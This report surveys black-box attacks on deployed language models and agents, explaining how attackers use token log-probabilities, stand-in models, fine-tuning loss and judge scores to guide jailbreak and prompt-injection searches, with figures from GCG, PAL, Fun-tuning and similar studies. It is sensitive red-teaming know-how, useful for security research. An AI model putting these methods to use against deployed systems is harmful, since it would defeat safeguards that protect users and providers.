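# Intermediate feedback signals in black-box attacks on deployed language models and agents

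## What an outside attacker can see

A black-box attack on an AI system is an attack by someone who can send it inputs and see its outputs, but has no access to its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or anything else inside it. Almost everyone who uses a commercial model through a website or a programming interface is in that position. Most attempts to make such a system misbehave fail, and the attacker must then decide what to try next. The attacker has no reason to build on one failed attempt rather than another unless something in the output shows that it came closer. An intermediate signal is any measurement that ranks failed attempts by how close they came to success.

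The attacks in this report target language models and the agents that developers build on them. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It generates text by picking one of these tokens, appending it and repeating the process. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to read an inbox, search a website or make a payment. The model receives the tools' output as more text. The target is the system under attack, and a query is one input sent to the target together with the output it returns.

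### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack on these systems by whose intent they violate. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer by trying to get content that the designer trained or configured the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by hiding an instruction in material that the agent will read. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that injection is possible because language models work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

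Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its mystery novels and configures it never to reveal an ending. A reader who gets it to reveal one has jailbroken it. Somebody has to read the reply to know whether that happened. A full account of the last chapter counts as a jailbreak and a refusal does not, but a remark that the gardener's alibi deserves a second look is debatable.

One example of an injection uses a pair of tasks from the travel environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built. The user asks the agent to reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. The attacker wants it to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris, and plants instructions to do so where the agent will come across them. The attack succeeds only if the Paris booking exists afterwards, so nobody needs to interpret the agent's prose. The attack counts as a failure whether the agent looked up Paris prices and stopped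 there or ignored the planted text.

The standard benchmarks follow this division. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful strings that the target must reproduce exactly and 500 harmful requests for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as success. A human sometimes had to judge whether an attempt was reasonable. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) used a simpler test, which counted an attack as successful when the reply contained none of a fixed list of stock refusal phrases. Such string matching proved fragile. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing how many tokens the target was allowed to write could move the measured success rate by up to 30%.

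HarmBench is their replacement: 510 harmful behaviours, with a common procedure on which they compared 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. Its central quantity is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the inputs that attack method $g$ produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply of up to $T$ tokens, $y$ is the behaviour the attacker wants, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the reply shows that behaviour and 0 otherwise. The result depends on $c$, so Mazeika and colleagues tested candidate classifiers on replies that open with a refusal and then comply, on random harmless paragraphs, and on text showing some other harmful behaviour. Many classifiers from earlier work did poorly on these. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*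 (2026) rates the HarmBench classifier's agreement with human judgement as comparable to GPT-4's, which is good, but whether a jailbreak has succeeded is still a matter of judgement.

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments and pairs each with every attacker goal in the same environment, which gives 629 test cases. Short programs then inspect the state of the environment to decide whether the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the same framework with 60 open-ended tasks and 560 test cases in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Its tasks take 7.1 steps on average, against 3.49 in AgentDojo. The third-party text in them includes helpful instructions that the agent has to follow, so a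 defence cannot score well by ignoring every instruction in that text. *AutoDojo* (2026) and *PI-Hunter* (2026), two later projects on automated injection testing, both use AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

All four benchmarks score each attempt as a success or a failure. This suits a final tally but is nearly useless to an attacker whose attempts all fail. Any finer signal has to come from what the attacker can observe of the target.

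### Five levels of access

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: full knowledge of the model, output scores without the internals, and generated output alone. Deployed systems also give attackers a filter's bare verdict and an agent's visible actions.

An attacker with the model's weights can compute gradients. A gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each part of an input would move the output, so the attacker can use a failed attempt to estimate which tokens to replace. This is the richest feedback available, but Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable because tokens are discrete and small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour a great deal.

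Token probabilities give an attacker more detail than the text of a reply. Suppose two attempts on the mystery chatbot produce the same refusal, word for word, but the probability that the reply would have opened with the culprit's name was one in a million in the first attempt and one in ten thousand in the second. An attacker who can see the probabilities learns that the second attempt made that opening a hundred times more likely. Not every interface returns these probabilities, and in 2023 and again in 2024 OpenAI narrowed what its own returned.

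An attacker who sees only the model's text can still get some information from a failed attempt by comparing replies. For example, a model told to keep a mystery's ending secret may refuse flatly, refuse but discuss the plot in general terms, or drop a hint about the gardener. Identical refusals give the attacker no way to rank one attempt above another. When the replies differ, a human or machine has to read and rank them, and the ranking will be only as good as that reader's judgment.

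An allowed-or-blocked answer gives the attacker even less information. Many deployed systems put a separate filter before or after the model, and a blocked user may see only a fixed notice. Each query then yields a single bit, so the attacker can't distinguish an input that barely tripped the filter from one that was nowhere near passing.

Observed actions come last in this order because someone who plants text on a web page is usually not a party to the conversation between user and agent, and sees only the effects that reach the outside, such as an email arriving or a booking appearing. If nothing happens, the agent may have resisted the instruction, never opened the page, or obeyed but failed at the task. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. Observed actions can rank higher if the attacker buys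 access to the same agent and runs it on their own account. The attacker may then see every tool call, and a log showing that the agent searched for Paris hotels before it stopped gives much more than one bit of information.

### Query attacks on image classifiers

Researchers first measured how much harder attacks become with the loss of each level of information on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is a picture changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet the classifier mislabels it. Early attacks used gradients. The first black-box attackers had no access to the target's gradients, so they trained a substitute model and attacked that, hoping the altered pictures would fool the target too.

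*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used the confidence scores that the target returned with its labels instead of a substitute model. The method moves one pixel value slightly up and then slightly down, and estimates the slope at that pixel from the difference in the scores. Inception-v3, a standard classifier of the time, took 268,203 pixel values as input, so one full gradient estimate would have needed 536,406 queries. To avoid this, the method updated small batches of pixels, starting with the important ones.

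A few months later, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) showed that the final label alone was enough to attack even large classifiers of natural images. Its Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph by small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. On one network the attack took about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge, though the changes became too small to notice much earlier. A strong gradient attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. The Boundary Attack also worked on two commercial recognition services from Clarifai, using only the brand or celebrity name that each returned.

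Brendel and colleagues then tested the Boundary Attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had seemed to stop gradient attacks. A basic gradient attack failed outright against these networks, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with input changes only modestly larger than it needed on ordinary networks. This showed that the defence had hidden the gradient signal without removing the underlying weakness.

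The cleanest comparison of access levels is Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues' *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018). They attacked one classifier under three restrictions, each time trying to make it assign a specific wrong label chosen at random.

| What the classifier returned | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
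| Top label with its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

Returning only the label multiplied the median number of queries by more than 200 but barely lowered the success rate (measured on 100 pictures for the last row and 1,000 for the others). Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries for one of its services at the time. At that price, the median attack would have cost under $30 a picture with full probabilities and roughly $6,500 with labels alone. Withholding scores therefore made attacks much more expensive but gave little protection against an attacker willing to pay.

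The way they managed without scores matters for language models too. Lacking a probability, Ilyas and colleagues made a substitute for one. They added random noise to the current picture many times over and recorded how high the desired label ranked on average across the noisy copies:

$$\widehat{S}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x+\mu\,\delta_i)$$

where $\delta_i$ is random noise, $\mu$ sets its strength and $R$ is larger the higher the desired label stands in the returned list. A picture that keeps the label under noise sits deeper inside the region the attacker wants than a picture that loses it. They called $\widehat{S}$ a proxy score, and the name fits any number that an attacker uses in place of the true goal because it is easier to observe. This one costs many queries for each value, which explains much of the 2.7 million.

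Later attacks needed fewer queries. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) estimated a gradient direction from the yes-or-no answers near the boundary, and so needed far fewer queries than earlier label-only attacks. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 stand-in models to guide its attack, and changed the top label from Google's commercial image service for 91% of pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries each. That average is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.7 million, because any wrong label counted as success in the later experiment. But most of the work had clearly moved from the target to models the attacker owned.

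### From prompt suffixes to attacks through an interface

Language models resisted such attacks for some years because a token, unlike a pixel, cannot be changed by a small amount. People wrote jailbreaks by hand. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appends a string of tokens to a request and improves it step by step. At each step, GCG uses gradients to find promising replacement tokens, measures exactly how each candidate changes the probability of a compliant opening, and keeps the best one. This requires the model's weights, so they ran it on small open models and copied the resulting suffixes to commercial ones. Counting a request as broken if any of several suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. The spread shows the weakness of copying suffixes. The attacker gets no feedback from the target while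 building them, and so cannot adjust them if the open models are a poor match for it.

*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) builds on the observation that only the first half of a GCG step needs gradients. That half shortlists candidates, and the second half compares them, which only requires querying the model. The attack therefore runs the first half on a local model and the second on the remote target through its interface. Because the gradient was a rather weak guide to begin with, a modified version of the attack can do without the local model, though it then needs more queries.

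### Propose, score, keep

These attacks differ widely, but each repeats a loop of proposing changes, scoring the results, and deciding what to keep. The Boundary Attack proposes random steps, while GCG uses gradients to choose which replacements to propose. Nasr and colleagues divide the loop into four steps and also use it to describe programs that learn from rewards which prompts to write, as well as human attackers. A person follows the same loop when they reword a question after reading a refusal.

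Generating candidate prompts is easy now that any language model can rewrite a prompt in a hundred ways, and an attacker can simply keep the best one so far. The hard part is scoring them. Image attackers had two advantages. The Boundary Attack starts from an image the classifier already gets wrong, which is trivial to find, and it measures progress by the distance to the original photograph, which takes no queries to compute. It needs the classifier's label only to check that the image is still misclassified after each step. An attacker facing a chatbot that refuses has no successful prompt to start from and no measure of how far a refused prompt is from an accepted one, so they have to build a score from whatever the chatbot returns.

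## Why partial feedback shortens a search

A combination lock with six dials of ten digits each has 1,000,000 possible settings. If the lock shows only whether it is open or closed, someone without the combination needs up to 1,000,000 tries, or about 500,000 on average. Suppose instead that each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit. They can then turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and go on to the second. Each dial takes at most ten tries, so the whole lock takes at most 60, or 33 on average.

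This is a smaller version of an example in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search would take fifty billion billion tries on average, but if each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Simon wanted to explain how people solve problems such as finding a proof. They try a step and pursue that line only if the result looks like progress. He argued that signs of progress play the same role in problem solving as stable intermediate forms do in evolution, because both let a search keep partial results and build on them.

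Feedback can shorten the search without showing which dials are right. Suppose a display shows only how many of the lock's six digits are correct. Someone who turns one dial at a time and watches the total can still open the lock within 55 tries, one to read the starting total and at most nine more for each dial. A lamp that lights only when the latest setting is better than the one before works about as well.

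All these versions assume that the dials are independent. A correct digit stays correct whatever happens to the other five, so the search never has to go back to it. The words of a prompt are not independent, since a phrase that helps in one prompt may do nothing in another. Simon cautioned that the reduction in tries may also be smaller in biological evolution than in the safe example. A real attack therefore can't be expected to reduce the number of tries as much as in that example, from a million to 60.

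Information theory gives a way to compare the two locks. One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and the full combination amounts to about 20 bits. The first open-or-closed answer supplies about 0.00002 bits on average, because it is almost certain to be "closed". The first click or silence from a dial supplies about 0.47. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models and predicts that the number of queries $N$ an attack needs falls in inverse proportion to the information $I$ that each query leaks:

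$$N \propto \frac{1}{I}$$

Query counts on seven language models followed this law closely, for jailbreaks and for two other kinds of attack. Showing the attacker the model's reasoning, or the raw scores behind its token probabilities, added about half a bit per query and cut the median jailbreak from thousands of queries to tens. If the law holds, a 10- to 100-fold reduction implies that outputs without this information leaked only about 0.005 to 0.06 bits per query, so half a bit was a large increase.

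### Oracle attacks in computer security

Ordinary computer security has many systems that leak this kind of partial feedback. An oracle is any part of a system that reveals whether a guess is right or getting closer, usually without its designers intending it. An oracle attack uses those answers to guide a systematic search.

A University of Washington operating systems exercise describes a classic attack on a system that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. The attacker places the guess in memory so that its first character is at the end of one page (a fixed-size block of memory) and the rest is on a page that the system has not yet loaded. The system loads the second page only if the first character is right, and the attacker can detect this. Finding the character therefore takes at most 256 tries, and the attacker then moves the boundary along by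 one character. An eight-character password takes at most 2,048 tries this way, instead of roughly 18 billion billion.

Other oracles are much less precise. Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is, and compression shortens repeated text. If an attacker can get a guess into the same compressed message as a secret, a guess that matches part of the secret makes the encrypted message slightly shorter. Other things also affect the length, so a single measurement is weak evidence. But an automated attack can repeat the measurement many times and average out the errors, so even a weak correlation with the right answer can be enough.

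### When every attempt fails

An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded is like someone facing the lock without clicks. The first success ends the search, so this feedback comes too late to guide it. Feedback about success is more useful to an attacker who works on many test cases at once and can apply what worked on one to the next, though this attacker also needs some initial successes.

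Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, put numbers on this for attackers that are themselves language models, trained by reward to write prompt injections. The training method has the attacker model write a group of $K$ attempts at the same test case, gives each a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and compares the rewards within the group. Attempts that did better than the rest become more likely in future. If all $K$ attempts fail, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. The same happens if all $K$ succeed. Yin and colleagues call a group informative if it holds at least one success and at least one failure. When each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of that is

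$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

where the two subtracted terms are the chance that all attempts fail and the chance that all succeed. For groups of ten it comes to:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All ten fail | All ten succeed | Informative group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 99% | almost 0% | about 1% |
| 0.1 | 35% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

At a success rate of one in a thousand, the attacker needs about 1,000 queries to get one informative group. Larger groups hardly change this. A group of 100 is informative about 9.5% of the time, roughly ten times as often as a group of 10, but it also uses ten times as many queries. If the success rate is zero, groups of any size are uninformative.

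Yin and colleagues average the formula over all their test cases, which can hide differences in success rate between cases. If every case has a 5% success rate, 40% of groups of ten are informative. If one case in ten has a 50% success rate and the rest have none, the overall success rate is still 5%, but only 10% of groups are informative. Those groups all come from the easy cases, so the attacker gets better at cases where it could already succeed.

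A reward is sparse when it is almost always zero because success is rare. A dense reward differs between attempts even when all of them fail, so failed attempts can still be informative. An intermediate signal lets the attacker replace a sparse reward with a dense one.

### The Price equation

Biologists use an equation named after George Price to describe how selection changes the average of a population. It applies equally well to a set of prompts. Let $z_i$ be the score of attempt $i$, and let $w_i$ be the number of copies of it that the attacker carries into the next round, scaled so that the average of $w$ is 1. The change in the average score from one round to the next is then

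$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

The first term is the part due to selection. It is a covariance, which is positive when the attempts with more copies tend to be the ones with higher scores. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits it into two factors:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)=\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread, and $\beta$ is the slope of copies against score, which measures how strongly selection follows the score. Selection raises the average only to the extent that the scores vary and the attacker acts on that variation, so there is no gain if either factor is zero.

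An attacker tries four settings of the lock, which have 0, 1, 1 and 2 correct digits, an average of 1. With the display that shows the total number of correct digits, the attacker can drop the worst setting, keep the middle two and keep two copies of the best. The new set has 1, 1, 2 and 2 correct digits, an average of 1.5. The variance of the original four is 0.5 and the slope is 1, so the formula gives the same gain of 0.5. Without the display, the number of correct digits still varies, but the attacker can't tell which settings have more, so the expected gain is zero.

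The second term covers everything that changes a score other than selection. *Price's equation made clear* groups these effects under the name transmission. For an attacker, they come mostly from rewriting an attempt before trying it again, and blind rewriting usually makes a good attempt worse. If five of the six digits are right, there are 54 ways to change one dial. One opens the lock, eight leave the number of correct digits unchanged, and 45 make a correct digit wrong. For the search to progress, selection has to remove bad changes faster than rewriting produces them.

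Frank calls the equation a notational description of change. It holds for any search, so it cannot predict which one will work. It also tracks the average, while an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed. This section uses it to distinguish scores that fail because they don't vary from scores that fail because they don't steer selection towards what the attacker wants.

Research on training language models shows the same separation. Developers commonly train a model using scores that a second model, called a reward model, gives its answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount has a lower limit proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores. A thousandfold drop in variance makes the limit ten times longer. The proof holds however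 accurately the reward model ranks the answers.

They then built a reward model that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all nearly the same score. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved more slowly under this perfect ranker than under reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of its answer pairs correctly but spread their scores more widely. In the first rounds of training, one of the imperfect reward models even did better than the true reward itself. (The "true" reward in these experiments was a strong reward model that stood in for human preferences.)

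Whether this applies to an attacker, and how much, depends on how the attacker uses the scores. If the attacker trains a model with the scores as rewards, the updates are larger when the scores are further apart. A search that keeps the highest-scoring attempt uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate score is always best for this kind of selection. Small differences between scores don't hurt such a search unless rounding or noise hides them.

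### Noise

Most signals from a language model vary when the same query is repeated. Suppose that a comparison of two attempts picks the better one 60% of the time. An attacker who repeats it 25 times and goes with the majority will be right with probability

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{25-k}\approx 0.85$$

at 25 times the cost. The cost rises steeply as the signal weakens, because the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the margin over a coin toss. To reach the same 85%, a comparison that is right 55% of the time needs about 100 repeats, and one that is right 51% of the time needs about 2,500.

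Voting can slow the search. If the attacker is choosing between a step forward and an equal step back, following each comparison gains 0.2 steps on average, because 60% go forward and 40% go back. Voting over 25 comparisons gains 0.69 steps per decision, but that is less than 0.03 steps per comparison. An attacker who can easily undo a mistake therefore does better to act on each comparison and accept some errors.

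A noisy signal that is good enough at the start of a search can be useless near the end, when improvements are rare. On the lock with five correct digits, 45 of the 54 possible changes do damage and one helps. An attacker who makes random changes and keeps those favoured by a comparison that is right 60% of the time will accept 30 harmful changes for every helpful one. At 85% the ratio is still about eight to one. The comparison has to be right about 98% of the time before the attacker accepts as many helpful changes as harmful ones, and that takes roughly 100 votes per decision.

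Voting also removes only errors that vary between repeats. If a judge model (a language model or classifier that scores an attempt) always favours long replies and is asked 25 times, all 25 votes will share that bias. Varying and consistent errors can be quite different in size. In *PRISM* (2026), a judge's scores for summaries differed by about 0.04 points between repeats on a four-point scale. Changes to the judge's question that targeted particular properties of a summary moved the scores about two and a half times as far as neutral changes did.

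### When the score and the goal part

A proxy score can rise without progress toward the true goal. Suppose the lock's owner has changed two of the six digits, but the dials still click at the old combination. The attacker follows the clicks and gets all six dials to click within 60 tries, but the lock stays shut. The proxy score has reached its maximum of six, but only four digits are correct.

The Price equation shows where such a search stalls. Let $g_i$ be how close attempt $i$ really is to the goal. If the attacker copies attempts in proportion to how far their scores lie above or below the average, the part of the change in $g$ that is due to selection is

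$$\Delta\bar g=\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)$$

Early on, settings with more clicks also tend to have more correct digits, so the covariance is positive and both averages rise. Once the four unchanged dials are set correctly, the score varies only with the two dials where the clicks are wrong. A setting with one of the new digits now scores lower than one with the old digit, so selection removes it.

The clicks still shorten the search even though they reveal an outdated combination. If the attacker guesses that two of the six digits have changed, there are 15 possible pairs of dials and 81 ways to reset each pair, which leaves 1,215 settings to try instead of a million. Similarly, a proxy score can help an attacker even if it tracks the goal for only part of the search, provided that the attacker notices when it stops doing so.

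For example, one of the four public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested spread its scores more widely than the other three for every language model they trained. The language models learned to score highly on it, but it ranked answers inaccurately, and the gain did not carry over to the true reward. Even the better reward models in their experiments stopped helping if training went on long enough, and the true reward could then begin to fall.

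Scores for jailbreaks can go wrong in the same way. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) labeled 61% to 70% of harmless prompts containing no attack as successful jailbreaks, because it was detecting whether the model had answered. An attacker who trusted such a judge on the mystery chatbot would soon collect friendly replies about the setting and the author that didn't reveal the ending.

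### Five tests for a signal

These ways of failing give five questions to ask of any intermediate signal.

1. Do failed attempts get different scores? An attacker can check this by scoring a batch of failures. The answer can change during a search, because it depends on the attempts as well as the signal. Razin and colleagues proved that the same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and give almost identical scores to another's.

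2. Does a higher score mean that the attempt is closer to the true goal? The usual measure is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly, and it should come from attempts like those the attacker actually makes. One of Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked 76% of pairs correctly on answers from a standard dataset, but only 59% on answers from the model it was meant to train. Attackers have the further difficulty that nobody can directly observe how close a failure came. They can only check whether high-scoring failures lead to success more often when they build on them.

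3. How much does the score change when the same attempt is repeated? The differences between attempts have to be large compared with this noise, or the attacker must pay for repeats. Repeating the query does not reveal a constant bias, which belongs under the second question.

4. How many queries does one usable ranking cost? A token probability can come with a single reply. Ilyas and colleagues' proxy score for images took many queries, and a majority vote multiplies the cost of every comparison. Scores computed on a model that the attacker owns use no queries to the target.

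5. Can an outsider observe it? A company's own red team, the people who attack its systems to find weaknesses before others do, may see token probabilities, the model's reasoning and a full log of the agent's tool calls. Someone who plants text on a web page may see none of these. A success rate that depends on such signals describes an attacker with inside access, and an outsider may do much worse against the same system.

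## Token probabilities and stand-in models as signals

Of all the signals open to an outside attacker, a model's token probabilities come closest to the lock's clicking dials, because almost every edit to the input changes them. Interfaces that return them usually give their logarithms, called log-probabilities. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, and for a long phrase this product becomes inconveniently small. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Attackers then reverse the sign and call the result the loss, so a lower loss means a more probable phrase. For an input $x$ and a target phrase of $M$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_M$, it is

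$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p\big(y_m\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}\big)$$

GCG minimises this quantity, and researchers still use it. In *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026) ran GCG with the same objective against models that can answer before all their layers have run.

The attacker also has to choose the target phrase. Ideally, an input's score would be the total probability of every reply that does what the attacker wants, but there are far too many such replies to add up, as Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdvPrefix*. The usual substitute is the probability of an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The attacker can write this opening for any request without knowing the answer, and it is short enough to score with little computation.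 A model also conditions each token on the text so far, so a reply that begins by agreeing is more likely to go on to comply.

### One step of a random search

A toy chatbot greets every visitor with "Hello". Someone wants it to open with "Ahoy there" instead, and can add four words to the end of their message. A random search changes one of the four words, checks the probability of the target phrase, and keeps the change if the probability rises. The table shows the starting words and three changes, with invented probabilities.

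| Added words | "Ahoy" comes first | "there" follows "Ahoy" | Whole phrase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue table seven lamp (start) | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| blue table seven river | 0.003 | 0.4 | 0.0012 | 6.73 |
| blue harbour seven lamp | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 5.12 |
| blue table tax lamp | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.00025 | 8.29 |

"Hello" is still by far the most likely opening in all four rows, so the visible reply never changes, but the loss clearly ranks the attempts. The search keeps "harbour", which made the phrase six times as likely, and starts the next step from it. If the chatbot always picks the most likely token, the search succeeds once "Ahoy" becomes more likely than "Hello" and "there" is the most likely word after "Ahoy".

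### Searching on a remote model

Hayase and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct produce 574 harmful strings word for word, a harder task than a jailbreak. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model running on their own computer, to shortlist random edits to the prompt, then used the target's log-probabilities to choose which edits to keep. The attack produced 79.6% of the strings with a limit of 10 cents of queries per string, and 86.0% with a limit of 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80.

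Much of this success came from the starting prompt. A purpose-built prompt produced 28% of the strings before any search, whereas a search from random tokens solved only 2 of the 20 strings tried. String length also mattered, and the attack produced 97.9% of the strings no longer than the 20-token prompt. Hayase and colleagues then retried the 39 longer strings that had failed, using a prompt twice as long and a higher spending limit, and the attack produced all of them.

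Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used a simpler search to produce jailbreaks. They wrote a prompt template by hand, sometimes adapting it to the target, and then ran a random search on a suffix to raise the log-probability of a single word such as "Sure". With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported a 100% success rate on a range of models, including three sizes of Llama-2-Chat and the much larger Nemotron-4-340B. The results are strong evidence that the models were vulnerable but weaker evidence that the probability score is a useful signal, because the handwritten template also contributed to the attack's success.

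*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Proxy-Guided Attack on LLMs at about the same time as Hayase and colleagues' attack, and gives a better idea of what a stand-in model adds. At each step, the attacker uses gradients from a stand-in they own to propose edits, then uses the stand-in to discard the less promising ones. The attacker sends the rest to the target and keeps the one with the lowest loss there. The attacker can then train the stand-in on the target's replies to make the two models more alike. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested a version with no stand-in, which proposed edits at random. They tried 50 harmful requests, allowed up to 25,000 queries for each, and had two people label the replies.

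| Target | Random edits | Edits chosen by a stand-in | Stand-in also trained on the target's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | not tested | 78% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | not tested | 70% | 74% |

The stand-in nearly doubled the success rate on Llama-2-7B. Training it further changed the results by only two or three requests out of 50, sometimes up and sometimes down, which is too few to tell whether it helps. An earlier method that rewrote prompts without using probabilities had a success rate of 4% on Llama-2-7B but 80% on the June version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the advantage of using probabilities depended heavily on the target.

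Both teams also found that a good score can make up for poor proposals. Sitawarin and colleagues' improved version of GCG made Llama-2-7B produce the target phrase for 94% of requests. When they proposed edits at random instead of using gradients, the rate fell to 78%, still above the 56% for the original GCG with gradients. Hayase and colleagues' version without gradients or a stand-in likewise did about 30% better than the original GCG on Vicuna 7B, an open model.

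### Transfer between models

An attacker runs a stand-in on their own machines, so they can score any number of candidates without querying the target, paying its provider or leaving anything in its logs. They still pay for computing. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that PAL cost only 40% as much to run without its stand-in as with it.

An attacker can use a stand-in model to shortlist candidates, as in PAL, or run the whole search on it and copy the result to the target. Copying works when the input transfers, meaning it has the same effect on both models. Sitawarin and colleagues give two reasons to expect transfer. Many models share a similar design and much of their training text, and some share a base model. Developers also train many open models on the outputs of larger commercial ones, which passes on some of the commercial models' behaviour.

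A stand-in model can resemble some targets more than others, even within one family. Hayase and colleagues used one version of Vicuna to choose edits while they kept querying another. The 13-billion-parameter version was almost as useful for choosing edits against the 33-billion version as the 33-billion version itself, but it was much less useful against the 7-billion version. Success with copied inputs also varies widely. When Andriushchenko and colleagues copied their prompts to several Claude models, which return no log-probabilities, success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. *ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) copied the 25 best prompts for each request between five open models and counted a success if any of the 25 worked. Success rates ranged from 27% to 65%. The rate on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 10%, though separate filters around commercial models can lower such figures.

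Transfer also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker trying to get an answer to a refused request can accept many different responses, and a copied input needs to produce only one of them. When the goal was an exact string, inputs that Hayase and colleagues optimised on one open model never worked on another. A long search can make copying less reliable, because the inputs increasingly fit peculiarities of the stand-in that the target does not share.

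A stand-in model can be good enough for shortlisting candidate inputs even when inputs copied from it fail on the target. With Vicuna 13B as the stand-in and Vicuna 7B as the target, copying produced none of the exact strings, while shortlisting and then querying the target produced 38.8% of them. Using the 7B model itself, a perfect stand-in, raised this to 79.1%. Mistral 7B, which helped with the attack on GPT-3.5, had no safety training, so an input that made it comply would not have shown how to get past a refusal. It could still help predict which edits would make a phrase more likely.

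### A score from a fine-tuning service

Several providers let customers fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own examples, without access to its weights. The service reports a training loss so that customers can see whether the training is working. This loss is closely related to the one in the formula above, since it measures how improbable the model finds the reply in the customer's example. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fun-tuning* that when fine-tuning leaves the model almost unchanged, the reported loss approximates the original model's loss on those examples. They tested this on Google's Gemini models, whose standard interface returned no log-probabilities.

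The reported loss was noisy. Labunets and colleagues compared it with average log-probabilities from Google's separate service for businesses, and the two agreed almost perfectly for long replies. For short replies, the loss also included an unexplained amount that varied between inputs, which made them harder to compare. When they used the loss to choose among ten random variations of a question, they usually picked one of the best few, though not always the best.

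One study tested whether losses could guide an attack by using them to search for extra tokens to place around each of 40 handwritten prompt injections from a public benchmark. It then repeated the search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Target | Original injections | Search guided by random numbers | Search guided by the reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
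| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

A little under half of the improvement came without any signal, because the search tries many variations of each injection and counts the best. Using the loss to guide the search added about 21 percentage points more on both models. This advantage was less clear after transfer. When Labunets and colleagues tried the inputs found on Gemini 1.0 Pro on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, those from the guided search succeeded 86.5% of the time and those from the random search 82.5%, a difference within the measurement error.

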